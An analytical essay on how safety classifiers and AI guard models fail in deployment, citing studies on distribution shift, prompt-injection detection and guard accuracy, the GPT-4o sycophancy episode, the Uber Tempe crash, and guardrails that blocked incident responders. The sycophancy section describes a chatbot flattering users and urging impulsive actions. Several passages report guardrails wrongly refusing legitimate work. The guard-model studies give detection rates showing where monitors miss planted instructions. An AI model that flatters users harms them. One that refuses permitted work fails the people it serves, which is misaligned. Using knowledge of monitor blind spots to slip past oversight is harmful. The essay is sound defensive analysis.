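Estimating the base rate from the share of conversations flagged is unreliable when harms are rare. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1%, the detection rate is 90%, and the operator believes the false positive rate is 1%. If that belief is exact, the formula gives the correct base rate. If the real false positive rate is 1.1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Labelling a random sample is safer but slow, because 10,000 conversations would contain about ten harmful ones, give or take six.

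The correction also assumes that the mix within each category of harm stays the same. For a classifier with one score for "harm", the total amount of harm may be the same in deployment but include more fraud and less violence. The distribution *p*₁(*x*) then changes, and adjusting the base rate won't fix that.

Ray describes a way to set a threshold without knowing the base rate. The operator collects *n* known violations and scores them. To miss at most a share *δ* of violations on average, the operator ranks these scores from lowest to highest and blocks everything that scores at least as high as the one in position (*n* + 1)*δ*, rounded down. The guarantee holds if violations in deployment resemble random draws from the pool that supplied the collected ones. It does not depend on how common violations are, so it still holds under prior shift, but it no longer applies if the violations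 themselves change.

It also needs a reasonable number of violations. With fewer than 19, the only rule guaranteed to meet a 5% target is to block everything. Ray's test had 35 violations and used half of them at a time to set thresholds, so this happened to all 23 models. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks.

### Familiar harms in an unfamiliar form

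In theory, covariate shift doesn't require a new threshold. If a score of 0.02 is as accurate for a long email thread as for a short post, the operator should still treat it as a 2% probability, and only the number of flags will change. But a classifier approximates the true probability only for inputs like its training examples. For other inputs, its score is an extrapolation.

A detector can work less well in deployment simply because inputs are longer than those it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a request. They add little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. Probes trained on short requests worked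 poorly on long ones, and training on long requests cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The team instead changed how a probe combines its readings across a text. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model reduced errors further. The new designs dealt with length, but the paper lists conversations with several turns among the shifts the team did not fully solve.

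*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector built at IBM from 40,000 Reddit posts. Posts from a forum called SuicideWatch served as examples of self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers served as harmless examples. Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on 20,000 items from internal logs of people using language models, including both prompts and replies. Five people labelled the logs, and they kept only the items on which all five agreed. Zhang and Ren also had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, to find out whether machine-written text contributed to the detector's errors.

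| | Reddit test posts | The same posts, paraphrased | Language model logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% |

These rates imply that the logs contained only 89 true cases, about one in 225 items. This rarity explains the fall in the bottom row. If both error rates had stayed as they were on Reddit, only about 20% of the flags in the logs would have been correct, compared with the actual 30%. Rarity cannot explain why the detector caught a smaller share of the true cases, missing 57 of the 89. According to the paper's abstract, false refusals make such detectors almost unusable, but the false positive rate was lower in the logs than on Reddit, with 74 false flags in 20,000 items.

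A lower threshold could have recovered part of the loss. The false positive rate also fell, so the old cut-off was in effect stricter on the logs than on Reddit. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between their averages shrank from about 3.9 standard deviations to 2.3. Lowering the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 1.8% would raise detection to about 59%, with about 13% of flags correct. The remaining fall in detection, from 96% to 59%, comes from scores that rank harmful items above harmless ones less reliably. Real traffic would probably be harder still, because the study removed every item on which the labellers disagreed.

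On the paraphrased posts, detection fell by 26 points while the false positive rate barely changed, so the threshold explains almost none of the loss. The paraphrasing itself may have caused some of it. In one example from the paper, the paraphraser cut a long post to three sentences and dropped the writer's remark about feeling alone.

When Zhang and Ren retrained the detector with its false alarms from the logs as a third class, it caught 93% of the cases in the logs, and 82% of its flags were correct. So the text contained enough information to distinguish most real cases from false alarms. But the new training examples came from the same logs as the test data, which tends to inflate a classifier's scores.

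Inputs can also change inside the system, even when users write exactly as before. Some classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and a new version of the model produces different numbers for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, imitated such updates by adding noise to the embeddings of comments from news sites. Before the noise, their toxicity classifiers had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one. With enough noise, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so no threshold would have worked better than chance.

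The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring it would have seen a modest drop. Yet they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%. A classifier of this type is confident when an embedding lies far from the boundary between toxic and harmless, and noise can move an embedding far past that boundary, onto the wrong side.

The experiment used random noise in place of a real update. By the paper's formula, the noise was more than half as long as the embedding itself by the time the classifiers' performance collapsed, and a real update might make smaller or more systematic changes. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier's confidence is a poor warning of failure, but weak evidence about how often updates break classifiers. OpenAI's advice to recalibrate custom thresholds after an upgrade is sound, but recalibration helps only if the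 classifier still ranks inputs correctly, and checking that requires freshly labelled examples.

A change in format can hurt a safety system's performance as much as a change in wording. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to moderate text). Its F1 was between 0.66 and 0.86 on eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, but 0.10 on records of an AI agent's steps and tool calls. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 2 to 9 points on the ordinary tests and 49 points on the agent records.

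The team then wrote out 1,000 safety cases in several formats and trained the model to treat the versions of each case alike. F1 on the agent records rose to 0.66, with almost no loss on prompts and replies. They also tried three standard ways of rescaling the scores in place of their own calibration method. Without calibration, the gap between confidence and accuracy on agent records was 26 points. The three methods cut it to between 9 and 22 points, but F1 stayed at 0.66. Rescaling brings the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy but doesn't change how the inputs rank, so it has the same limit as a new threshold.

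### The same input with a different meaning

If 30% of harmless customers mention weapons to a hunting shop's chatbot, instead of 1%, and people planning violence write as they did before, the likelihood ratio for mentioning a weapon falls from 40 to 1.3. The ratio for asking when someone leaves work is still 10, so that question should now rank first.

The old score still ranks mentions of weapons highest. If the shop is willing to flag up to 2% of harmless customers, the right rule is to flag only the question about leaving work, which catches 20% of planned violence. With the old score, any threshold low enough to flag that question also flags every mention of a weapon, so it flags 32% of harmless customers. To stay within 2% using the old score, the shop would have to flag one in fifteen of the messages that mention weapons, chosen at random, which would catch 2.7% of planned violence.

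Ray tested 123 tool calls by AI agents, giving each two backgrounds that changed the action's meaning but not its text. In one version the user had asked for the action, and in the other the request came from outside material with no authority to instruct the agent. A monitor that sees only the call must score both versions the same. Adding the background was enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to score the unauthorised version higher in 116 of the 123 pairs, but a model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 as ties.

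For guard models, the tests that come closest to measuring concept shift are those in which an operator's written policy determines what counts as a violation, so the same action can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. Pham and colleagues used two such tests, and the small Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.04 on one and 0.57 on the other. PolicyGuard-4B, which its developers trained specifically to detect policy violations, scored 0.88 and 0.72. It scored only 0.07 on the agent records, so it was better at applying policies but not more robust in general. The policy tests also differ from ordinary moderation in topic and format, so the change in what counts as a violation explains only some of Qwen3Guard's poor results.

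### Harms absent from the training data

When an operator moves a violence classifier to a service with fraudsters, the classifier has no separate score for fraud. In the earlier table, the rule for violence caught fraud no better than chance.

Real guard models do better than that on harms outside their remit, but their performance still drops a lot. Ray tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on two small sets of agent behaviour. On 60 hand-made tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable calls. The second set had 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 instructions of the kind attackers plant in material an agent reads. The model flagged 54% of the planted instructions and blocked 10% of the ordinary tasks.

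The model blocked about the same share of harmless items in both sets, so an overly strict or lenient threshold does not explain the 31-point gap. The planted instructions were harder for it to distinguish from ordinary requests. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content covers only some of the ways an agent can break its rules. The size of the gap is uncertain, because with 35 instructions the true detection rate could easily be 40% or 70%.

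In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three guard models on a broader sample, made up of 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attempts to manipulate AI systems and harmless text. They gave each dataset equal weight.

| Guard model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Accuracy after a second model's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B (IBM) | 58% | 59% | 10% | 84% |
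| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 68% | 46% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 69% | 49% | 6% | 83% |

All three guards missed about half of the harmful items while flagging relatively few harmless ones. Their thresholds may have been too high, the harms may have been unfamiliar, or both. The paper gives each guard's results at a single setting, so the results don't show which of these explanations is true.

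The study's main purpose was to predict a guard's mistakes in places where privacy rules prevent people from reading the traffic. A second model looked at the input and the guard's decision and judged whether the decision was right. It was given examples from 12 of the datasets and tested on the thirteenth. The last column of the table gives the results for the best version, which used GPT-5.4, a large model from OpenAI. The gain is less surprising given that judging whether a yes-or-no decision is correct amounts to making the decision again, here with a much bigger model. For Qwen3Guard, however, the best version improved accuracy on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

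Smaller predictors also estimated the probability that the guard was right. On unseen datasets, those estimates were off by at least 20 percentage points on average. The predictors were better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be right. An operator who kept only the decisions ranked highest by the best predictors could accept between 38% and 52% of all decisions with an error rate of 15%. An operator can therefore use such a predictor to choose what to review first, but a cut-off such as "accept anything above 85%" would be unsafe without labelled data from the new source.

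### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers usually shuffle their data and set some of it aside for testing. The test examples are new to the classifier, but they come from the same forums, the same labellers and the same months as the training examples. A good result therefore shows that the classifier works on new data similar to its training data. A larger test set from the same source makes that measurement more precise but doesn't show how the classifier will perform in deployment.

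Shuffled data also lets a classifier rely on shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 samples to train detectors of malicious prompts. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector could get many answers right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, so the sources were easy to tell apart.

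Fomin then retrained the detector repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time and testing on it. The AUC fell from 0.996 with shuffled data to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four language models whose internal activity the detectors used, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data did not close the gap.

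A fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 is large at the settings operators use. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.996 catches about 92% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 0.912 catches about 34%.

The headline gap may be somewhat too large, because the lower figure pools scores from many separately trained detectors whose scales may not match. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1 to 25 points on the six with official test sets. The gap also did not depend on datasets with only one kind of prompt, since it was 12.5 points across a group of datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

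*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model, fell from 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on new prompts. The drop is often quoted as 85.3% to 33.8%, which understates it because 85.3% is the model's accuracy on all 1,445 prompts in the study, including the new ones.

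Harmful prompts also made up more of the new set (135 of 145) than of the public set (800 of 1,300). This difference does not explain the drop in performance, because by Young's totals Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

The fall is harder to interpret for deployment. Young supplied the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias toward styles of attack expected to succeed, so users' messages might be easier to classify. The model may have done better on the public prompts because it saw them in training, but Young could not prove this, and unfamiliar wording would produce the same result. A small fall is not always a good sign either. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it started at just 56.2% and misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts.

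Developers can test a threshold more realistically by measuring its errors on data chosen to differ from the data used to set it. Kramár and colleagues did this, and their test data included long conversations, which appeared in neither the training data nor the data for setting thresholds. A threshold that works only on the data used to set it then performs badly in testing rather than after release. Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, serves the same purpose. Both methods still rely on data that somebody thought to collect and label, so neither can test for a harm that nobody has considered.

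## Why some harms are missing from the category list

Somebody has to think of a harm before developers can collect examples of it. Most of these ideas come from laws, companies' usage policies, past incidents and guesses about what an attacker might try. These sources cover deliberate misuse and familiar accidents fairly well, but other harms are easy to overlook.

### Where categories come from

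*Poly-Guard* builds a moderation test from more than 150 policy documents, which a program collected from eight fields. They include the EU's AI Act, guidance from American bar associations and the rules of social networks. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted individual rules and grouped them into over 400 categories, about thirty times as many as OpenAI's moderation endpoint has. But most of the documents came from Western institutions and global platforms, and the paper acknowledges that it underrepresents harms specific to other regions.

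A list based on law omits harm that is legal. A chatbot that encourages a rash decision may break no law. Usage policies go further than the law, but they mostly concern what users must not do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sorts prompts into eleven categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, such as fraud, malware and political campaigning. None covers a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user, and the nearest is unqualified professional advice.

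A list of hazards based on past incidents can leave out harms that have not happened yet. Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 recorded crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. No test car had hit a pedestrian before one killed a woman crossing the road in March 2018. A list based on those earlier records would have put rear-end collisions at the top and left pedestrians out.

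A category list made by imagining attackers covers what malicious people want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a release at the time were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. But a well-meaning user who likes what the chatbot tells him is not an attacker, and he may not ask about anything that sounds dangerous.

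### Three kinds of gap

Some harms are missing because nobody named them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping makes a crash less likely, but a stationary car can block a fire engine. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later put the number at 74. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in road vehicles, defines harm as injury to people and defines hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. A car that stops as designed and delays an ambulance doesn't fit these definitions well. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt someone, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

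Other harms are visible only in a larger unit than the one the system scores. Koopman and Widen also describe mass strandings, in which many robotaxis stopped at once. One report attributed this to a concert elsewhere that had overloaded the mobile phone network. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 300 is stationary 1% of the time. If the cars stop independently, about three are stationary at any moment and traffic is barely affected. If they stop only when the network fails, all 300 block the streets together 1% of the time. Each car has the same record in both cases, so no score for a single car can distinguish them.

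The same applies to a fraud split across many accounts, or to a mood that builds up over weeks of chat. Scoring whole conversations helps with some of these harms. In *Poly-Guard*, for code generation, 12 of 14 moderation models did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, and for cybersecurity, 13 of 14 did. Tuzhykov's test of a commercial service found the opposite, so a larger unit doesn't guarantee a better decision. Even a whole conversation is too small a unit for detecting a fraud that uses a hundred accounts.

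A third gap arises when the harm depends on a fact that is absent from the input, such as who is asking. One prompt in a public dataset that Kumar and colleagues used asks for a US senator's home address. A stalker could type the same words as a constituent who wants to send a letter. If 1,000 people send this request and ten of them are stalkers, any threshold flags either all 1,000 or nobody. Suppose the system also has data showing that six of the stalkers and five of the others are under a court order to stay away from the senator. Flagging those eleven people catches 60% of the stalkers with only five false flags.

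A new definition solves only the problem of a missing category. A developer can define "blocking an emergency vehicle" and collect examples of it. But even a perfect definition of stalking would not help a classifier judge the request for an address, because stalkers and other users send the same words. Some harms have both problems. Mania in chatbot users, for example, lacked a category and is also hard to identify from a single message.

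### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Operators can also fail to measure a harm that already has a name. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree with its user. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly with reward signals, numerical ratings of the model's responses. Training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes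 prefer a response that agrees with them.

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions | Did not stop the release |
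| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved and felt in use | Some testers found it "slightly off" |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had no such evaluation | None |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

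OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI warned of risks to mental health but gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

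A stricter pass mark on the existing tests would probably not have stopped this release, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the responses, and flattery makes people like them more. Testing with ten times as many users would have measured the same misleading quantity more precisely. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is also a unit-of-analysis problem, because a month of encouraging answers can leave a person worse off even if each answer is harmless by itself.

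OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. Agreeing too readily is a much more serious fault when someone wants that kind of advice than when they want help writing an email. The company promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (WLRN, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel.

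The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. At the system's maximum braking force of 0.71 g, a car at that speed needs roughly 140 feet to stop, even allowing for the limit on how quickly the system could apply the brakes, so it had ample room to stop. The table, condensed from the NTSB report, shows what the software did next.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
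|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. Objects in the class "other" had no expected direction of travel, and the software treated them as stationary.

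The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The software predicted that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's observed speed, but only if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

People at Uber knew about jaywalkers and trained operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing the cars. Uber relied on the operator to handle this hazard, but the operator in this crash was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also blamed Uber's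 inadequate safety culture and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, so the missing behaviour in the software was one of several causes.

The system also had a rule much like a high threshold. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time. By a rough calculation, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of the actual 39, or about 17 mph if the brakes had reached the system's maximum force instantly.

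After the crash, Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and added jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation tested all the changes together, and Uber ran it knowing which crash the software had to prevent. Still, the times in the table support the result, since the car had covered most of the available braking distance before the original system registered an emergency.

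Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, to avoid interference with Uber's own system. When Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Connecticut Public (2018) reported investigators' early finding that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally". No sensor had failed, and the software had followed its design. The engineering standard ISO 21448 covers this type of hazard, in which a vehicle has no faults but its design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the first full edition of the standard four years after the crash.

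The standard distinguishes two kinds of inadequacy. An "insufficiency of specification" means that the designers' description of what the vehicle should do is incomplete or wrong. One of its examples is a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot process. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can remain harmless for years until a specific circumstance, called a "triggering condition", sets off the dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, the insufficiency of specification was that the design did not account for jaywalking, the performance insufficiency was the unstable classification, and the triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

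ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a vehicle's path, describes the goal as reducing the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can evaluate the known ones individually. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they need statistical testing for the unknown ones, because nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has described. The paper also notes that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. For the same reason, the number of categories on a moderation list is a poor measure of coverage, since one missing category may account for more harm than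 a hundred listed ones.

Statistical testing needs a lot of driving. If each trip has probability *p* of a certain kind of accident, the chance of *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trips without an accident rule out only rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times without hitting a pedestrian, a record compatible with one such crash in every 17,000 trips. Operators could also take over when they spotted a jaywalker, so the record was even weaker evidence about the software alone.

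Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before releasing a vehicle. The 2022 edition did add a clause on monitoring vehicles in use, which gives developers a way to find gaps in the specification after release. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

The standard leaves cyberattacks and deliberate abuse to other rules. By contrast, OpenAI's release tests in early 2025 covered malicious users in a good deal of detail but included little about a model that worked as trained and harmed people who meant no harm.

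### Thin coverage within a list

A listed category can still have too few examples. Kumar and colleagues measured this with versions of three open language models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the built-in safety training. They retrained the models with a standard method that shows a model a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt and makes the safe one more likely. Then they tested the models on harmful prompts from three other datasets.

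Prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts led to harmful responses 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for prompts in better-represented categories. The underrepresented categories together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
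| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Something besides the number of training examples clearly matters. The models gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse, the category with the fewest training prompts, but did badly on illegal activity, which had plenty. Perhaps other training makes some harms easier to recognise, or "illegal activity" covers too many different things. The figures also omit each category's rate of harmful responses before retraining, so they don't show how much retraining improved each one. A simple classifier could tell the test prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, so the two sets differed in more than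 their mix of categories.

A different training method, which presented the same examples in stages from easy to hard, reduced the rate of harmful responses to 7.5% for the thin categories and 4.4% for the others. So developers can get much more out of a few examples, although the rate for the thin categories was still about 1.7 times that of the others. Commercial models may do better, since even the original versions of these three models, with their safety training intact, rarely gave harmful responses on the same tests.

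The closest evidence for classifiers is *Poly-Guard*, which tested 19 moderation models and services. These systems did far better on hate speech than on identity misrepresentation, although Instagram's policies prohibit both. The table gives detection rates for five of the systems in five fields.

| System | Online communities | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
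| OpenAI's text moderation service | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's multimodal moderation service | 14% | 9% | 5% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 11% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2% |
| A guard that uses GPT-4o | 83% | 76% | 56% | 33% | 90% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3B | 87% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |

OpenAI's thirteen categories do not cover insider trading or forged legal documents, so its low results in finance and law are unsurprising. But missing categories cannot be the whole explanation, because the same services also caught few harmful items from online communities, where categories such as hate and harassment do apply. Their thresholds may have been high, or the test items, which language models wrote, may have been subtler than the content these services usually screen.

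Coverage improves when developers work on it. Between the first and fourth versions of Meta's Llama Guard, the average F1 on Instagram's categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the F1 for misinformation from 0.045 to 0.692. The F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth, so wider coverage may have slightly reduced accuracy on a familiar harm.

### Would one general category cover everything?

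If lists always have gaps, a developer might replace the list with a single category called "harmful", or add one as a catch-all. This idea has some support, since Granite Guardian and the guard that uses GPT-4o caught most of the harmful items in four of the five fields above, including fields that narrower services have no category for. A language model's training text covers insider trading and forged documents even if nobody trained the model to moderate content about them.

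But a general category also needs training examples, and somebody has to decide which ones count as harmful. Kumar and colleagues began with 92,840 pairs of responses from two popular public datasets, in which one response in each pair was labeled "better". In one dataset, 82% of the better responses were unsafe, because the label meant only that the other response was worse. In the other, 87% of the worse responses were safe, and many had lost because they were less helpful. After filtering, only 10,931 pairs remained in which the better response was safe and the worse one unsafe. To filter the pairs, the researchers had to define "unsafe" with a list, so they gave a language model a policy that covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

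As with network attacks, a general category catches more of a new harm that resembles its examples, but the resemblance is hard to judge in advance. The guard that uses GPT-4o caught between 33% of harmful items, in code generation, and 90%, in cybersecurity, though most people would consider the two fields closely related. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the catch-all group had the highest rate of harmful responses of any category, despite having about a tenth of the training prompts. That group mixes unusual harms with prompts that are not clearly harmful, so its result is only weak evidence about unfamiliar harms.

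The system also needs a defined response to a catch-all flag. Uber's software had a general class for unknown objects and put Herzberg in it several times. Because the software could not predict what an object in that class would do next, it treated the object as stationary. A reviewer who receives a conversation labelled only "harmful" has a similar problem, since a suicidal user, a fraudster and a person planning an attack need very different responses.

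A general category is still useful for harms that resemble known ones, but it helps much less with the other two gaps. When a fleet of robotaxis stops all at once, no single car has an unusual score, and the stalker's request for an address is worded exactly like the constituent's.

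## How classifiers harm people when nobody intends harm

A system may refuse a constituent's ordinary question because it lacks the fact that would distinguish him from a stalker. Nobody intended to harm him, since the designers wanted to stop stalkers and the operator applied one threshold to everyone. Unintended harm therefore includes wrongly acting against harmless people as well as missing danger. An operator may know that someone will be harmed, yet not target anyone.

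### From a harmless input to a harmful decision

During training, a classifier learns which features tend to go with harm. The word "bomb" is common in threats, so it raises the score for violence, but a student may also ask how not to bomb a test at school. That question comes from XSTest, a set of prompts that researchers use to check whether models overreact to alarming words. A guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Developers can fix such errors because the rest of the sentence shows what the word means.

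A better classifier can't help when the fact that distinguishes a harmful case from a harmless one is outside the input, as with the request for the senator's address. A high score then triggers a consequence such as a refusal, a ban or a call to the police. The person flagged is harmed if nobody who knows the missing fact and can act on it sees the case in time.

The expected number of harmless inputs that a system acts against each day is

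*N*(1 − *b*)*f* × *a* × (1 − *r*),

where *N* is the number of checks, *b* the base rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of false flags that would lead to action is *a*, and *r* is the share of those that somebody stops in time.

Suppose a system checks 100 million people once a day, nearly all of them harmless, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If every flag leads to action, the system mistakenly acts against about 100,000 people a day. If reviewers stop 95% of these mistakes, about 5,000 a day remain, or 1.8 million a year.

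The same total number of false flags, at the same 0.1% false positive rate, can be spread across everyone or concentrated on a small group. If errors were random, each person would have a 31% chance of at least one false flag in a year, since 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ is about 0.31. But the system could instead flag the same 100,000 people every day, because of how they write or what they do for a living, and never flag anyone else.

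Meta estimates in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes, or about 2.2 million a day, though the true number may be much lower. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At three million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes a day.

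By mid-2026, about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The same system can make errors on less than 0.1% of all posts and on about 9% of its removals.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an attack on its systems by autonomous AI agents. Its responders wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack material, including commands and malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

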